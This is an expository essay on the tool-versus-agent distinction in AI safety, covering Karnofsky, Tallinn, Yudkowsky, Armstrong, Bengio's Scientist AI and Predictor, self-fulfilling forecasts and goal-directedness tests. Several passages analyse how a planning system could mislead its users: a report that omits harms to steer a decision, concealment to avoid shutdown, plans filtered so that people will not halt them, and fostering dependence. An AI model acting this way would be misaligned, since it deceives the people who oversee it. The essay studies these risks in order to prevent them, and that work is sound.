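# Tool AI versus agent AI: how the line is drawn and why it is hard to make precise

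## Where the distinction comes from and what it was meant to do

A tool AI is an AI system that produces information or plans for a person to use but does not act on them itself. An agent AI chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. The difference matters in AI safety, the study of how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because many of the scenarios that worry researchers involve a machine acting on its own plans. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate, credits the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

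Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as his example. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can print that route, send it to a phone, or change the settings to see another. Karnofsky wrote that the program plans routes far better than he does and has no reason to trick him into taking one.

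He described the difference as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions also score well.

A version closer to real code appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a phone call and a series of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. The program goes through a fixed list of possible actions. For each action a, a prediction function f takes the action and the data D and returns the outcome to expect. A utility function U, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher meaning more preferred, then scores that outcome. The program keeps the best action:

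a* = the action a for which U(f(a, D)) is highest

Its last line is report(a*). Put execute(a*) there instead and the program becomes an agent in Karnofsky's sense.

So the tool's code also contains a utility function, U. This is consistent with Karnofsky's later statement that a tool has no driving utility function "of any kind", because the program only builds U from the user's request, sorts a list with it and stops. It has no instruction to make U large in the world, so Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. He also noted that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, without that function being what drives the program. The distinction therefore depends on the program's last line, and on whether programmers can really separate calculating from executing.

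### What Karnofsky was arguing against

The 2012 post reviewed the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, as a possible recipient of donations. As Karnofsky summarised it, the Institute argued that within 20 to 100 years somebody may build an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function and act to maximise it, and people will be unable to stop it. What people value is a tiny part of what a machine could pursue, so unless its builders take great care, the machine will pursue something else and in effect wipe humanity out. The Institute concluded that somebody had to develop a theory of "Friendly" utility functions, those reasonably in harmony with what humans want, before anyone built such a machine.

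A goal and the power to act are much more dangerous together than apart. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan will also find plans that its designers never thought to rule out, and if it executes what it finds, nobody reviews the plan first. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) gives a crude example in which someone asks a very powerful AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, which are to kill everyone or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent carries out the first, while a tool shows both to its user, who picks the second. Armstrong used this story to criticize the argument, since he doubted that real lists of plans would be so readable, but it shows that displaying plans is meant to let a person reject a harmful one before it is carried out.

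Deception is another worry. If people would switch an agent off on discovering its plan, a plan that includes concealment scores higher than the same plan without it, and the search can find the higher-scoring plan even though nobody programmed the agent to deceive. In the 2011 exchange, Tallinn was more concerned with side effects. A powerful system might turn the entire planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer.

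Karnofsky objected mainly to the proposed remedy. He wrote that even if the Institute built its Friendly machine with a formal argument that it was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument, he would still put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly machine's above 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, and it is best read as a strong hunch, but his reasons for it were more specific. The formula might fail to capture the values its authors had in mind, or it might capture them and the values themselves might prove catastrophic in an unforeseen way. The machine's model of the world might also contain a flaw that stays hidden until the machine has already changed a great deal. He thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and that switching on an all-powerful maximiser leaves no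 room for them.

Karnofsky wanted tools to supply the missing feedback. A tool would have no motive to mislead its user. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error that a user could catch. People could inspect its reasoning and predictions. Before building a candidate utility function into an agent, researchers could also test it safely by seeing what a tool using it would recommend. Karnofsky expected AGI to take the form of a general tool by default, and he supposed that such a tool could help so much with the problem of Friendliness that all earlier work on it would become moot.

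All of this concerns what the machine might do to its user and leaves out misuse by the user. In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky agreed that his imagined program would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He was more afraid that a person would use it to gain control of the world than that the program would run loose. He thought it would be safe with someone who had good intentions and accepted checks and balances from others. From the start, then, he claimed only that tools were safer than agents, and he treated misuse as a separate problem.

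### Agents, models and oracles

For Karnofsky, an agent takes actions to maximise a utility parameter. The textbook definition is much wider. In a widely used introduction to AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be regarded as sensing its environment and acting on it. Well before the safety debate, Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. By that standard, Google Maps would be an agent too.

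Under Franklin and Graesser's stricter definition, an autonomous agent must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and by acting affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and then waits for the next call, and its output does not normally change its later input. A word processor's spell checker typically fails for the same reasons, though one that monitored the typing and corrected errors as they appeared might well qualify. A thermostat clearly qualifies. Franklin and Graesser accepted that result as a risk of any definition, and they quoted Russell and Norvig's caution that the notion of an agent is meant for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents.

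Describing the systems that people now argue about requires some newer terms. Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try actions, giving it a numerical reward for the results, and shifting it towards the actions that earned more. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, so it can follow a question with an answer. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning on top. By itself, a language model only outputs text. A scaffold is ordinary software around a model that feeds its outputs back to it and connects them to other programs, so that when the model writes a command, a computer runs it. In such a system, the counterpart of Karnofsky's last line, report or execute, is often in the scaffold rather than in the model.

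An oracle is a system that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses and criticises various methods of controlling one. An oracle and a tool can look identical from the outside, and in 2011 Karnofsky still described his Google Maps program as "a form of Oracle". A year later he distinguished the two. The oracles he had found in the Institute's discussions were agents with their own utility functions, and people hoped to control them by cutting them off from the world. In another variant, the designers give the oracle a utility function that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully, which he thought was probably as hard to build as a Friendly AI. A tool, as he meant it, has no aims, so it does not need to be confined.

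An oracle can differ from a tool in having goals that extend beyond the current question. Suppose an oracle's utility function rewards it for being right over all the questions it will ever receive. It can then raise its score by making a self-fulfilling prediction or by influencing which questions people ask next, as one commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out. A tool scores the options for the current question, and its instructions do not refer to later ones. A commenter under Armstrong's post also drew the line at whether the system has a utility function that persists between questions, but was unsure whether the distinction would turn out to be coherent. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) allows an oracle to be either a tool without an agent's goals or a rational agent whose only possible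 action is to answer. It seems best to use "oracle" for any system whose output is restricted to answers, whether or not it has an agent's goals.

### Two contrasts under one name

Google Maps differs from the Institute's AGI both in leaving the driving to the driver and in covering little besides routes. Tallinn pressed Karnofsky on this in 2011, arguing that the program he imagined was one of two things. It was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level in some crucial respect such as programming or predicting people, or it was really an oracle, which seemed safe because he and Karnofsky had only considered it in a narrow domain. Karnofsky replied that he did not think of it as necessarily narrow. In the same email, he described the kind of AI he doubted would come first as self-improving, "all-domain" and "autonomous/acting". He wrote a capitalized AND between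 the items, treating them as separate properties.

They are separate. Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do, and a narrow system is one with low generality. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving it. Any mixture of the two is possible:

| | Advises a person | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Google Maps planning a route | An automated trading system that places its own orders |
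| **General** | A language model that answers questions in a chat window, with no connection to other programs | The same model in a scaffold that lets it run code and send messages to finish a task |

The trading system shows that a system that acts can do damage without being general. A commenter under *Superintelligence 15* put the cost of such systems' failures at hundreds of millions of dollars, without giving a source. The bottom row shows that a system can move from advising to acting without any change to the model inside it.

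The table also shows a weakness in Karnofsky's evidence. He proposed a general system that advises, which belongs in the lower left corner. But the software he cited as a track record was all specialised, as he said himself: Google Maps, Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri, the chess program Rybka, and Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could just as well have displayed its top answers with their scores. The good behaviour of these programs supports his case only to the extent that it came from advising people and leaving the action to them. If they behaved well because they had so little knowledge, their record is much weaker evidence about a general tool.

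One question is which criterion makes a system an agent. Karnofsky's agent has a goal and also acts on it, but a system can do one without the other. An oracle in a box has a goal and can do almost nothing to pursue it, while *Superintelligence 15* describes a hypothetical "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular books without trying to bring about any particular result. Only the autonomous tool counts as an agent if the criterion is acting, and only the oracle does if the criterion is having a goal.

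Another question is how narrow a tool has to be. If part of its safety comes from what it cannot do, then widening its range of tasks makes it less safe, even if it only ever gives advice.

It is also unclear whether a tool would remain a tool. Tallinn imagined someone connecting the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks it for the best next step and carries out each answer. Such a program could, for instance, send whichever internet packets the predictor said would most reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Asked whether such an extension would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He had written earlier that Google Maps will not drive a car unless the car's owner manages to connect the two, which no reasonable person would find easy or tempting. A system administrator who commented on the 2012 post said he does much the same thing in his job.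 He writes something that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

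## Advising versus acting

The most direct way to separate tools from agents is to look at whether the program reports its plan or executes it. Karnofsky's case for the safety of tools rests on this criterion and has four steps:

1. Calculating the best action and executing it are separate steps in a program.
2. Programmers can therefore put a report where the execution would have been.
3. A report has no aim beyond informing the user.
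4. So the program has no reason to mislead the user.

Karnofsky thought that calculating and executing can be separated in "most/all modern software". In the part of his 2012 post reprinted in the thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he also guessed that intelligence in general involves listing possible actions and scoring each one before executing any of them, though he was not highly confident of this.

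Critics answered that a program may have to act in order to calculate, because scoring its options well can require fresh data, and collecting data means doing something in the world. Karnofsky responded by holding the data set D fixed. If more data would help, the program can report what to collect and why, and its programmers might allow it a short list of safe actions, such as queries to a Google service. In his emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn applied his worry about side effects to an oracle that has to settle whether P equals NP, an open problem about the limits of efficient computation. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable question for people who worry about their oracle, but he had in mind a program that runs its algorithms on the hardware it already has. So the separation between calculating and acting holds for a program with fixed data and fixed hardware, but changing only the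 program's last line from "execute" to "report" imposes neither restriction.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

Written out in full, in slightly simplified notation, the program that Karnofsky sent to Tallinn runs as follows:

```
U = utility function built from the user's request
for each action a in the fixed list A:
    outcome = f(a, D)
    score = U(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far: best = a
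report(best)
```

Suppose a town council asks how to keep its centre from flooding. The first line turns the request into U, which gives high values to outcomes with dry streets and low costs. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand such requests about as well as a person does. The loop then compares actions ranging from sandbags to a new river channel, using f to predict their effects from a data set too large for any person to process. The last line opens a display that breaks the highest-scoring action into parts and shows its predicted effects at different times and under different assumptions.

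Karnofsky thought that only f had to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do in 2011. He asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, and Tallinn said it was definitely the prediction function.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had broader concerns. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) lists four "magical" components, meaning components whose workings nobody had yet described: understanding what the user wants, the model of the world, the method of finding a good plan, and the function that explains the plan to the user.

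Karnofsky had a fair answer about the user's wishes. If U leaves out something the council cares about, the council sees an odd recommendation, changes the request and runs the program again. This assumes the council can tell from the report that something is missing, so it depends on the explanation. The explanation also affects what the world model must contain. To explain things well, a program has to represent what its reader already believes and predict how the reader will take a given sentence, so its world model has to include a model of the user.

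Searching for a plan is harder than the simple loop makes it look. No program can try every possible action, and even Google Maps does not try every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a proposed solution by turning the faces, yet computer scientists needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. They had to study the structure of the puzzle and write new code. To outdo people on such problems, a planner must be able to do original research and write its own code. It will find a good plan at best, and which one it finds will depend on what its search methods find easily as well as on U. None of this makes the planner an agent, since it can write and run code inside a closed computer. But nobody could follow the whole search, even though the loop that describes it is easy to read.

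Yudkowsky's main objection concerns the last line. When Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the true explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure a cancer, people cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. After enough answers like these, users will want the program to produce plans they can understand. The program then has to choose among explanations by some standard.

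### Choosing a report

The council's problem can be made concrete with invented numbers. The best protection for the town is a wide channel that carries the river around it. The channel has a side effect, which is that it floods farms downstream about twice a decade. U came from a request about the town and gives the farms no weight. The program could send either of two reports:

| Report | What the council does | Score of the outcome under U |
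|---|---|---|
| The wide channel, with the damage to the farms | Builds a narrower channel that spares the farms | 6 |
| The wide channel, without the farms | Builds the wide channel | 9 |

A program that ranks reports by the outcome they lead to sends the second report, because the omission changes what the council does. The program needs no instruction to deceive, and every sentence in the report can be true.

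Rewarding accuracy as well fixes this only if accuracy is given enough weight. Suppose the full report gets 1 for accuracy and the report that leaves out the farms gets 0.6, and the program adds w times the accuracy to the score of the outcome. The full report then earns 6 + w and the other 9 + 0.6w, so the full report scores higher only if w is above 7.5. If leaving out the farms gained 30 points instead of 3, w would have to exceed 75. Any fixed weight fails once the gain from misleading the council is large enough, and such gains are likely on the most consequential questions.

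Ranking reports by accuracy alone avoids this trade, but if accuracy means how well the reader's beliefs match the facts after reading, a report can achieve it by changing the facts. Yudkowsky took an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient believes it and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was correct. Yudkowsky added that a program that ranked reports by how happy they made people would tend to persuade them to take drugs.

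Karnofsky has a good defence here, because his program ranks actions rather than reports. Its last line then displays the result in a fixed format, without using U. This seems right as a description of the program he wrote down, but it depends on what f predicts. A commenter in the thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that f(a, D) could mean what happens if people carry out a, or what happens if the program outputs a.

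If f predicts what follows when people carry out the action, the program compares the channels as engineering projects and ignores how the council would feel on reading about them. If f predicts what follows when the program gives a certain output, the output is itself the action, and the program again ranks reports by their effects. Because councils often ignore advice, the second version better forecasts what will happen, so a developer who wanted more useful recommendations might well prefer it. The claim that a report only informs is therefore true only of the first version, although both end with the same line.

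### Presentation and trust

Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, did not expect a very capable system's plans to be accurately described. A plan that ends in catastrophe might consist of hundreds of dull instructions to run a program, pay a laboratory or write to a politician, so the user would have to judge it by its summary. Armstrong wanted the summary to be reasonably accurate and uncluttered, and to match what an imaginary observer outside the universe would conclude after watching events unfold. This is hard to turn into an exact rule. If the rule is that people in the future must agree the summary was good, a plan could satisfy it by rewiring their minds.

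Armstrong concluded that the criteria for a good summary must serve the same function as a "Friendly" utility function in an agent, so designers still face the hard problem when they specify those criteria. They cannot solve it by asking the system for several summaries and picking the best, because they do not know the plan behind each one. They can train the system on toy problems or check a sample of its summaries. Armstrong thought these measures were better than letting an agent act freely, but provided weak security.

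Armstrong's other argument concerns which plans users would accept. An agent could start on a plan to kill named people one after another. A tool could not usefully propose that plan, because its users would become suspicious after a victim or two and stop. If the system takes this into account, it will discard plans that people would halt and keep those that nobody wants to halt until it is too late. One commenter replied that the same filter would make the plans more reasonable. Both seem to be right about different plans, since the filter removes those that people can recognise as harmful and leaves the rest. Armstrong also expected plans that bring the user back for more advice to score higher, because most plans go better if the system that devised them oversees them. This would bias the system towards making users dependent on it.

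Some commenters objected to Armstrong's assumption that nobody could follow the superintelligent system's reasoning. One cited spam filters, where engineers know how and why the method works even if they cannot explain each parameter. Another replied that more accurate methods are harder to interpret. The objection was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because the most capable systems today are large neural networks whose inner workings researchers only partly understand.

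A tool AI offers protection only when its user rejects harmful plans. Suppose that one plan in a hundred would do serious harm. If the user catches nine out of ten of those, one plan in a thousand does harm. If the user follows every recommendation, one in a hundred does, the same as for an agent that executed the same plans. Tallinn's "master" program, which carries out each answer automatically, is the extreme case, but a person can fill the same role. For example, if a doctor orders the recommended protein because nobody could check it anyway, the doctor's approval delays the plan but does not screen it for harm. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what a person's approval of a suggestion achieves. It depends at least on whether the person could have recognised a bad plan, which varies between plans and may become less likely as users grow used to good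 advice.

### Scientist AI

These objections apply to systems that select a plan or a report from many candidates, but most of the objections would not apply to a system with nothing to select. Many different plans might satisfy the council, but if the council asks how likely the wide channel is to flood the farms, the rules of probability allow only one answer for a given set of evidence and starting assumptions.

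Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads a research programme built on this idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a Scientist AI, which explains observations and estimates probabilities. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring one outcome over another when all else is equal) and intelligence (acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it). They argue that a system needs all three to cause the loss of control they fear, and that removing any one would prevent most forms of it. Making a system report instead of execute only reduces its affordances. Scientist AI is also meant to have no goals, and its only affordance is to output probabilities.

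The design has two parts. A world model produces theories about what causes what and gives each one a weight by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor, the prior, is larger for shorter theories, and the second is larger for theories that fit the evidence. An inference machine then estimates the probability of a possible answer to a question by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. If two theories of the river have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and give the chance of flooded farms as 5% and 60%, the result is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, regardless of how the council is likely to react.

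Real questions involve far too many theories for an exact calculation, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly from examples that the world model generates. Because the theories are separate from the network and written as statements about causes, people can read them even when they cannot read the network. The separation also means that more computing power should bring the network closer to the right answer without new data. The system also treats human writing as evidence about the world. It records that someone wrote a sentence and separately estimates whether the sentence is true, so that it does not learn to repeat what people say, including their lies.

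Bengio and colleagues recognize that agency might still emerge, so they add several safeguards. Training uses a fixed set of data and changes only the system's own parameters, so the system gets no reward for altering the world, unlike an oracle rewarded for its long-run accuracy. The system also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry a plan from one query to the next. Users must avoid questions with contradictory premises, because a probability conditional on something impossible is undefined and any answer would count as correct. A theory that includes a hidden agenda needs a longer description, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. A second copy of the system can also estimate the harm an answer might do and block the answer if the risk is above a set limit.

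This is a much better answer to Yudkowsky than changing the last line of a planner. The council wanted a plan, though, and has received a probability. To get a plan, somebody must ask about many possible channels and keep the best, which recreates Karnofsky's loop around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking, and that a user could turn it into an agent with a scaffold that repeatedly asks what an agent would do next and does it.

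### The argument in its 2026 form

The 2025 proposal made its case without equations, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the component that answers questions, now called the Predictor. Its main requirement is consequence-invariant training. Training may correct the Predictor for assigning the wrong probability to a future event, but it may never favour a version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The same rule applies to choosing which saved version to release, so developers would break it if they tried several versions on the public and kept the one with the best results.

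The central theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set threshold even with a guardrail checking its answers:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the authors group all possible Predictors by how large their training error is. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. (These figures are only an illustration.)

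The theorem is close to arithmetic, so the guarantee depends on whether R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many related queries in a coordinated way, which rarely happens by accident. For C, they argue that training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous versions. Both arguments are plausible for harms that take long coordination. They are weaker for a harm that one bad answer could cause, and the guarantee doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It also excludes misuse, hostile prompts, scaffolds that turn the Predictor into an agent, and interactions between Predictors.

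The design is incomplete because the step that sorts raw text into observed facts and mere claims exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. The paper proposes experiments to test an implementation, such as checking that it treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X" and that its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. The plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, but the paper suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on the same objective could provide early evidence. The paper's case is theoretical, and its assumptions about language and training still need to be tested experimentally.

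### Forecasts that come true when announced

So far the argument for a predictor has assumed that each question has one right answer. Some questions have several, because the answer affects the event. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a bank is to fail this month and publishes the reply. If the forecast is 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is indeed 10%. If the forecast is 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. A forecast q is self-consistent when

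q = the probability of failure, given that the regulator announces q

Both the 10% and the 90% forecast would be correct once published. They would also be equally accurate, since a correct forecast q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 in both cases. If the higher forecast were 99% instead of 90%, its expected error would be only 0.0099, and a system rewarded for its accuracy after publication would do best by starting the bank run. Training on fixed data removes that reward, but something other than accuracy must still determine whether the system forecasts 10% or 90%.

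Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose dealing with this by asking the system a counterfactual question, such as how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the answer. That question has one answer, say 20%. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that its premise becomes false as soon as somebody reads the reply. Once the regulator publishes 20%, some depositors leave and the real chance might rise to 35%. The counterfactual answer gives the system no means of steering the outcome, but it describes a situation the regulator is not in. That may be acceptable where the forecast has little influence, but in a bank run, the forecast's influence is most of what the regulator needs to know about.

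In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues include the announcement in the question put to the Predictor. The Predictor estimates the bank's chance of failure for each forecast the regulator might announce, and the scaffold looks for self-consistent forecasts, meaning those that would still be correct once announced. If there are several, the scaffold picks one by an explicit rule that people have audited, such as preferring the safer one. There may also be none. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the announced forecast is 50% or more, which cuts the chance of failure to 5%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 70%. No forecast would then be correct once announced, so the scaffold picks one that comes as close as possible, here just under 50%.

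With the safer-option rule, the scaffold announces 10% and the bank probably survives. Most people would approve, but the system as a whole has chosen a forecast for its effect, which the separation between informing and acting was supposed to prevent. Still, people can read and argue about the rule behind this choice, whereas a preference hidden inside a neural network would be much harder to find.

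The 2026 paper studies whether a Predictor could still develop a preference of its own and use such ties to pursue it. In its example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and whatever chance of an upward step the Predictor announces, between 25% and 75%, becomes the true chance. A Predictor could steer the number towards +5 by announcing 75% whenever it is lower and 25% whenever it is higher. But up and down are symmetrical in this example, so a Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant must announce 25% at −3 if it announces 75% at +3. At −3 it would then push the number away from +5, and the steering fails. The paper notes that steering towards zero is symmetrical and remains possible. It also requires invariance only of the training process, because a real Predictor will make asymmetrical errors along the way.

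Heitzig would rather leave the system nothing to choose, so he has it report a set of probabilities. Write f(C) for the chance of failure once people have read the set C and acted on it. Readers may take only part of the set seriously, so he requires that

C = the set of all values f(C′), where C′ is any part of C, including the empty part

Whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting probability lies in the set, and the set contains only probabilities that can result this way. Several sets can meet this condition. Heitzig picks the smallest, which always exists by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski about ordered collections. When the forecast doesn't influence the event, the set contains just the ordinary single probability.

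For questions like the regulator's, he also restricts the answers to intervals. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the interval runs from the chance of failure with no forecast to the value reached by announcing a forecast, updating it for the reaction, and repeating. In the bank example, announcing a 20% chance of failure raises it to 35%, and if no forecast between 20% and 90% is self-consistent, the updates climb to 90%. The report would be "20% to 90%", which leaves out 10% even though an announcement of 10% would also come true. If depositors were calmer and the starting point were 12%, the report might be "10% to 12%", which would leave out the possibility of a run.

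Heitzig acknowledges that his smallest set need not contain every self-consistent forecast, and he offers a variant that does. The designers, rather than the oracle, must therefore choose between the variants, and their choice determines whether the public reads about a 90% chance of failure. Like the rule in the scaffold, this leaves the decision to people who can defend it, but the forecast still affects the bank.

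### What the last line settles

An engineer can usually tell whether a system reports or executes by looking at its code and the connections around it. The difference matters in practice because someone can refuse to carry out a plan that is only reported, which protects against any plan whose harm is plain to a reader.

The criterion does not distinguish a version of the flood program that compares channels as engineering projects from one that compares reports by what the council will do after reading them. Both end with a report, so both count as tools, but only the second could omit the farms because of how that would affect the council's decision. A harmless automatic step, such as fetching river levels from a public database before calculating, does not make a program dangerous either. To know whether the council can rely on the report, one has to find out what the program selects for,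 and whether that includes the council's own behaviour.

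## Pursuing a goal

Asking what a program selects for amounts to asking what goal it has, which suggests another way to separate agents from tools. By this criterion, a system is an agent if it pursues a goal and a tool if it does not, regardless of whether it executes anything. Applying the criterion requires a test for whether a system has a goal, and the most obvious test fails.

### A utility function for anything

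Every system maximises some utility function, so the obvious test of whether a system pursues a goal, which is to look for such a function, rules nothing out. One function that always works assigns 1 to every course of events in which the system does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a utility function that returns 1 as long as it twitches in the way it does. Karnofsky had the same point in mind when he remarked that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps.

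Many people in AI safety once relied on "coherence arguments" to predict that advanced AI would pursue goals. These arguments rest on theorems showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorems imply nothing about goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, restates his argument in two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The reply accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that Shah missed an important connection between consistency and goals.

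Shah's argument seems right as far as it goes. Nobody can write down the twitching creature's utility function without already knowing how it will twitch, so the function predicts nothing. A better test must therefore exclude utility functions that are fitted to behaviour that is already known. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions that one could do this by forbidding the utility function from referring to the system's own actions, or by penalising complicated utility functions.

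### The intentional stance

Most attempts to build such a test start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When people play against a chess computer, most of them predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the position, then asking which move would be best. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The players could in principle predict the move from the physics of the computer's circuits or from a careful reading of its program instead. For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody who uses the intentional stance to explain and predict it.

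*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes up three of Dennett's examples. A thrown stone follows a parabola. Supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that particular curve, so Newton's laws are the better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. For a game-playing program, the goal is clearly the better explanation. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

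The Go network, used alone, turns a board position directly into a move. Unlike Karnofsky's planner, it doesn't score the outcomes of the alternatives. A system can therefore have a goal by Dennett's criterion even if nothing inside it compares outcomes.

This raises the worry that the goal exists only in the observer's mind. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact about which an observer can make educated guesses. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. *The intentional stance*, a university teaching page, describes his thought experiment about Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. If they never need to think of people as having beliefs, perhaps people have beliefs only for observers as limited as other people. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss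 objective patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. For example, a woman who has promised to be home by six may drive, take a train or walk. These movements have little in common physically, but anyone who knows about the promise can predict where she will be.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes this a condition for attributing goals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and what unites these cases is the goal, since no single chemical explanation covers just them. One switch explains everything an ordinary thermostat does, so its behavior doesn't need a goal to unite it. That is a good reason not to count the thermostat as an agent, although Franklin and Graesser's definition does. The condition also makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, because many systems fall between a switch and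 a hungry animal.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs, one step at a time. A device, in their sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each output from what has happened so far. They describe an agent by its goal instead, and predict that it will usually choose whatever serves that goal best. The observer does not know which rule or which goal is the right one, and so averages over many of each. Let M_d be the probability that the average over devices gives to the observed actions, and M_g the probability that the average over agents gives to them. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

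P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The experiments used a triangle that moved up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead of it. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 possible contexts, and about 10¹⁴ rules that assign one move to each context. Each agent had the goal of reaching a particular one of the four balloons, and made mistakes at an unknown rate.

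Suppose that the triangle makes T moves, that exactly one move is optimal for a given goal at each step, and that the triangle picks the optimal one k times. Averaged over all possible error rates, the probability of the observed moves under that goal is

(1/3)^(T − k) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/(number of ways to choose k moves out of T)

M_g is the average of this over the four goals. For the devices, each context contributes a factor. If the triangle was in a context n times and made the four possible moves a, b, c and d times, the factor is

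3! × a! b! c! d! / (n + 3)!

M_d is the product of these factors.

Now suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only optimal move towards the magenta balloon. The probability under that goal is 1/11 and the goal has a weight of 1/4, so M_g is at least 1/44, or about 0.023 (other goals can only add to it). P(agent) also depends on the route. If the triangle runs down a straight corridor, repeating one move in one context, then M_d = 3! × 10!/13! = 6/1716, or about 0.0035, and P(agent) is at least 13/15, about 0.87. If the route winds through five contexts, and the triangle visits each twice and makes the same move both times, each context contributes 3! × 2!/5! = 1/10. M_d is then 0.00001, and P(agent) exceeds 0.999. The triangle is equally good at reaching the balloon in both cases, but on the winding route the device description needs a separate rule for each context, while the single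 goal still accounts for every move.

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along several paths and scored both descriptions on each. Each score in the table is −ln of the probability that a description assigned to the path, so lower is better, and a gap of 1 means one description assigned the path about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
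|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
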